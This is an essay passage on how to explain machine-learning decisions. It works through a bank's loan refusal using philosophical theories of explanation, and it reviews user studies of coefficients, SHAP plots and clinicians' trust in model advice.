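Van Fraassen's *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation* (1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. Such a question has three parts: the topic (what happened), the contrast class (what could have happened instead) and the relevance relation (the kind of reason the person wants). For example, someone who asks why Adam ate the apple may want to know why he didn't eat a pear instead, and the answer is that Eve offered him an apple. If they want to know why he didn't refuse it, the answer has to give his motives.

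The refused borrower's question changes with the contrast in the same way.

| She wants to know why | Answer |
|---|---|
| The bank refused her instead of lending | Her predicted risk of 40% is above the limit of 20% |
| The bank refused her but approved another new customer | She has high debt |
| The bank refused her but approved an existing customer with high debt | She is new |
| The model predicted 40% for her when the average is 10% | Both features, with a share of 15 points each |

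Few borrowers ask the question in the last row, which is the one Shapley values address. A borrower may also want different kinds of reasons. She may want to know how the model reached 40%, why the bank chose a limit of 20%, or what makes people default.

Van Fraassen judges an answer by how likely it is to be true, how strongly it favours what happened over the alternatives, and whether another answer makes it irrelevant. In one of his examples, each department of a university admits women and men at about the same rate, but the university admits a smaller share of women overall because they tend to apply to the departments that reject more people. If Janet is rejected, her choice of department explains it better than her sex does, because her sex adds nothing once we know the department. In the loan table, debt likewise seems to explain an indebted borrower's risk only until we know that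 the borrower is an existing customer.

The philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that this theory puts no limit on the relevance relation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*, they pointed out that someone could define a relation of "astral influence" and use the positions of the stars to explain when a person died. Van Fraassen can reply that accepted science excludes such a relation, but then he is relying mostly on science to tell good explanations from bad ones. The encyclopedia adds that a person's interests can decide which question to ask without deciding which answer is correct. So the borrower may choose the comparison she cares about, but the bank may not pick whichever measure of importance gives the most convenient answer.

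### What would have been different

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) describes a stricter test from the philosopher James Woodward. Under this test, a causal explanation combines a general rule with the facts of the case, and shows how the outcome would have differed if those facts had been different. Birth control pills don't explain why a man who takes them doesn't get pregnant, because he wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. The imagined change must be an intervention, meaning that it alters the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause.

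The bank can easily intervene on a trained model by changing one entry and running the model again. By this test, the refused borrower's debt helps to explain the model's prediction for her, but if the bank uses model A, her lack of savings doesn't.

A rule may also hold only within a certain range. A spring pulls back in proportion to how far it stretches, until it stretches too far and breaks. Similarly, the bank has to say that its 30 points for high debt apply only to new customers.

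Changing the debt recorded in a borrower's file is a different intervention from repaying the debt. If the borrower repays by emptying her savings account or borrowing from a relative, several facts about her change at once, and the bank's records don't show how those changes would affect her chance of default. Woodward's test therefore supports a causal claim about the model's output but not about her chance of default.

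Some philosophers also want an explanation to describe the mechanism in as much relevant detail as possible. Such an explanation suits a developer who has to repair a network, but not the borrower.

### How people choose causes

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) surveys more than 250 publications on how people explain things to each other. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They pick one or two causes, partly through bias, and usually ask about events that surprised them. They also explain in conversation, where each person adjusts to what the other already knows. Miller concludes that showing someone a full chain of causes does not explain the event to them, because most people couldn't interpret the chain.

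He also reports that people find a statistic unsatisfying as the reason for an event unless someone explains what causes the statistic. This is a problem for the bank, because its best evidence is that 40 of 100 similar borrowers defaulted, and it doesn't know why they did.

These findings describe which explanations people accept, and those are not always the ones that would inform them. According to research that Miller cites, people find explanations with fewer causes more believable and more valuable. A bank could exploit this by naming only the borrower's debt when other factors also affected its decision.

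### Six parts, and what goes wrong without them

A writer can decide what belongs in the explanation by leaving out one part at a time and seeing what the reader would then get wrong.

A useful explanation should start with the contrast. If the bank reports a risk of 40% without mentioning its own limit of 20%, the refusal seems to result from the model alone.

The bank should then name the few features that mattered most and say whether they acted together. If it names only debt, existing customers with high debt may worry about their own loans, even though the bank approved all 200. If it names both features but not the interaction, the borrower may think either one alone would have led to a refusal.

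The explanation should include the group of past cases, even though Miller's finding about statistics seems to count against it. The 40 defaults are a statistic about people like her, but they also caused the model to predict 40%. If only 10 of the 100 had defaulted, the model would have predicted 10% and the bank would have approved the loan. The count therefore passes Woodward's test as an explanation of the prediction, though it doesn't explain why anybody defaulted. The bank also has to give the size of the group, because a small group would be much weaker evidence.

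The bank should also say what would have changed the decision, because the borrower can't tell that from a list of reasons like the one in an American lender's notice. It should start with her debt, which she can change.

Readers also need to know how faithful the explanation is, and whether it is faithful to the model's decisions or to its predictions. As an explanation of the complex model, the bank's regression is 100% faithful to the decisions, because it makes the same one for all 1,000 borrowers, but its prediction for the refused borrower is 14.4 points too low. The bank can check its explanation against all four kinds of borrower because there are only two yes/no features. With 35 features, it would have to test a sample, and could report, for instance, that the model refused 96 of the last 100 applicants who matched the description.

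The last part is a warning about causes. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice*, a 2026 review of risk models in heart surgery, stresses that such explanations approximate a model and don't describe a causal mechanism. SHAP has identified the amount of urine a patient produces during the operation as one of the strongest contributors in these models. Low output may be an early sign of trouble, in which case forcing it up would not make the patient safer. If the bank leaves out the warning, the borrower may take out an expensive loan elsewhere to clear her debt, believing this makes her less likely to default.

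### The explanation for the refused borrower

With all six parts, the bank's letter could read:

> We refused your application because our model predicted a 40% chance of default, and we refuse loans above 20%. The prediction was this high because you have high debt and are also a new customer. If only one of these were true, we would have approved the loan. The model based its prediction on 100 past borrowers who were also new customers with high debt, 40 of whom defaulted. Without the high debt, it would have predicted 10%. We checked this explanation against the model for every combination of the two factors, and it is correct. It describes our model and our records, but it does not show that repaying your debt would lower your chance of default.

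If the bank used its linear regression, it could instead send an explanation based on the coefficients: 1.4 + 10.8 + 13.4 = 25.6%, which is above 20%. The small neural network's exact calculation is 0.05 + 0.05 × max(0, 1) + 0.30 × max(0, 1 + 1 − 1) = 0.40.

| What she might want to know | Coefficient account | Exact account | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her predicted risk | 25.6% | 40% | 40% |
| The prediction without her debt | 14.8% | 10%, if she redoes the sum | 10% |
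| What high debt does to an existing customer | Adds 10.8 points | Nothing, if she redoes the sum | Not enough for a refusal |
| The past cases behind the prediction | Not given | Not given | 100 borrowers, 40 defaults |
| Whether repaying would make her safer | Not given | Not given | Not known |

The coefficient account accurately describes the regression and leads the applicant to the right practical conclusion, since she would have got the loan without the debt under either model. Its three numbers also cover every applicant, so a reviewer who has read them knows how the regression will treat the next person, whereas the bank must write and check a new letter for each kind of borrower. For the reviewer, the four-row table of predictions and default rates would be better than any number of letters.

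The letter is short because the model has only two features. With more features, each of the six parts would tend to grow, and a reader might stop reading before the warning. Experiments are needed to test whether the parts help real people.

### When people can see the coefficients

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 people, that tested coefficients as an explanation. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear regression. The researchers randomly varied whether the regression used two features or eight, and whether participants could see its coefficients. The predictions were always the same, so any difference in participants' behaviour came from what they were shown about the model.

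In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the coefficients of the two-feature regression were best at guessing its predictions. They also reported slightly more confidence in their model than people who saw the eight-feature regression as a black box had in theirs. But they followed their model's predictions no more closely, although copying those predictions would have made them more accurate on average.

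The researchers also included an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The regression added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to those in the rest of the country.

Two later experiments suggest why. When people made their own estimates before seeing the regression, those who could see its coefficients corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. When the display included a note that an apartment had an unusual layout, the harm from showing the coefficients essentially disappeared. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the extra numbers had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms.

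This is good evidence that being able to predict a model's output doesn't enable people to notice its mistakes. It also gives some support for including the number of similar past cases in an explanation. A note that the records contained no one-bedroom apartments with three bathrooms might have had the same effect as the researchers' note about the layout, though they did not test this. The participants were members of the public recruited online, so experts might behave differently.

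### Plots and clinical language

Many recent studies have involved doctors. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) showed clinicians a model's result alone, with a SHAP plot, or with a SHAP plot and an interpretation in clinical terms. The study measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far people move from their first estimate towards the model's, divided by the distance between the two. A weight of 0 means they ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it.

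| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The differences were statistically significant for faculty and residents but not for fellows. The clinical text made the advice more acceptable, but the clinicians who read it also had the plot, so these figures don't show how well the text would work alone. An increase in weight from 0.34 to 0.73 is an improvement only if the advice is right.

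Interviews with heart specialists in *Prescribing a dose of transparency* give one reason a plot may need an explanation in words. Most participants liked SHAP once someone had explained it, but one clinician said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is." Another wanted the display to include normal ranges, which would provide a contrast. Many approved of SHAP because it agreed with their clinical experience, but that is a weak reason to trust it, since a plot can match a doctor's expectations and still misdescribe the model.

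*How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026) tested three kinds of explanation on 39 nurses and physicians. The model predicted which hospital patients would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five patients, participants saw an attribution, a counterfactual and a rule in random order. They rated their trust and understanding, and could revise their list of the five most important features. All three had positive effects, and attributions had the largest. Nearly half of the participants preferred to see several kinds together.

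That preference fits a letter that combines several parts. The ranking of the three kinds of explanation is less certain, because the attribution display included every feature from the other two and so gave people more information. The model correctly classified all five patients as high risk, so the study couldn't show whether any explanation helps clinicians notice a false alarm.

### Understanding, trust and better decisions

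Two 2026 reviews of such studies seem to disagree. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers clinical decision support in general, and *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* covers scans and other images.

| Review | Trust or similar attitudes rose | Performance improved |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 4 of 10 studies | 5 of 13 studies |
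| Medical imaging | 24 of 33 assessments | 23 of 34 studies |

In the first review, explanations made no difference to performance in six studies and made it worse in two. The reviews probably differ partly because their studies compared different things. The review of decision support describes the effect of adding an explanation to a model's advice. Many of the imaging studies compared doctors before and after they received help, or measured how often doctors agreed with the model, which doesn't show whether the doctors were right. In one imaging study, accuracy in diagnosing neurosurgical patients rose from 82.5% to 88.5% with a model that included explanations, but the model's advice alone might have produced that gain. The less favourable figures are therefore the better guide to what explanations add, although both reviews count studies, which gives small studies as much weight as large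 ones.

Clinicians often follow a model's advice when its predictions come with explanations. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a 2025 study of predictions about who needs hospital care, they did so 86% of the time on average. The study warns of automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. An 86% rate would be fine if the model were nearly always right, so judging it requires separate rates for correct and incorrect advice.

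*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025) separates measured understanding from the feeling of being informed. People who scored higher on a test of how well they understood the features made better decisions with the system's help. People who found the explanations useful, or who trusted the system more, were more likely to accept its advice when it was right. But they were also more likely to abandon their own correct answer when the advice was wrong, and the two effects cancelled out. The study suggests that an explanation should aim for testable understanding, because feeling informed did not lead to better decisions.

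Letting people see the evidence may also make them more careful. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who used the underlying evidence tended to report relying on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to report relying on it more. The link with explanations was weak (a correlation of 0.26), and sceptical people may be more likely to look at evidence in the first place. Still, the finding gives the bank some reason to include the count of past borrowers as well as the story about debt.

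### Testing in place of explaining

Some philosophers think explanation is unnecessary if a model has passed good enough tests. In 2019 Alex John London pointed out that doctors have long prescribed drugs such as lithium because trials showed that they work, without knowing why. He argued that medicine should judge models in the same way. Maya Krishnan, whose 2020 paper Räz cites, doubts that interpretability has a clear meaning or is an important problem in its own right. Afroogh and colleagues want qualified experts to test and certify the performance of complex systems instead of explaining their outputs afterwards. They separate trust, a feeling of confidence, from reliance, which can rest on verified results without any understanding. They exclude simple models from their criticism and accept that explanations can help developers find faults.

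London is right that a model's track record does more to justify its use than any explanation, but his comparison with drugs sets a high standard for testing models. Drug trials compare patients who get the treatment with patients who don't, while most tests of a model only compare its predictions with old records. But a trial of the pneumonia models might have revealed the danger to asthma patients only after some of them had died, whereas a readable rule revealed it beforehand.

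Tests also measure a model's performance across many cases. A model that is right about 95% of applicants may still have refused one applicant because of a wrong entry in her data, and she would know to check that entry only from an explanation of her own case.

Krishnan doubts that explanations have value apart from what people do with them. If that doubt is correct, each part of an explanation must help someone correct an error, change a decision or judge the evidence. A borrower who only wants to get the loan next year would then not need the count of past cases, and the reviewer would not need the advice about repaying.

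### Explanations that persuade

Another objection is that explanations work by persuading people. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) notes that readers of long explanations tend to believe whatever sounds plausible, without checking its accuracy or logic. Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports on a *Nature Medicine* study of physicians and laypeople, which found that adding explanations to an AI's recommendation might do more harm than good in some situations.

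As Miller points out, the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it can have different aims. He writes that if a system's purpose is to win someone's trust, a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better. A bank could not defend giving a borrower such an explanation, because the borrower needs the true reason to contest the decision.

People sometimes need to trust a model more. Participants in the apartment experiments would have done better to follow the regression more closely, and *Adjust for Trust* proposes offering supporting explanations mainly when a user's trust is low. But a fluent explanation can raise trust just as much when the model is wrong. A good explanation should lower trust in incorrect advice, and the review of clinical decision support found studies in which explanations did lower clinicians' trust in such advice.

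The bank can test whether its letter has that effect before sending it to anyone. It could give loan officers a set of refusals, some based on a wrong debt entry, and attach the letter to a random half. The letter is useful if officers who read it catch more wrong refusals without overturning more correct ones.
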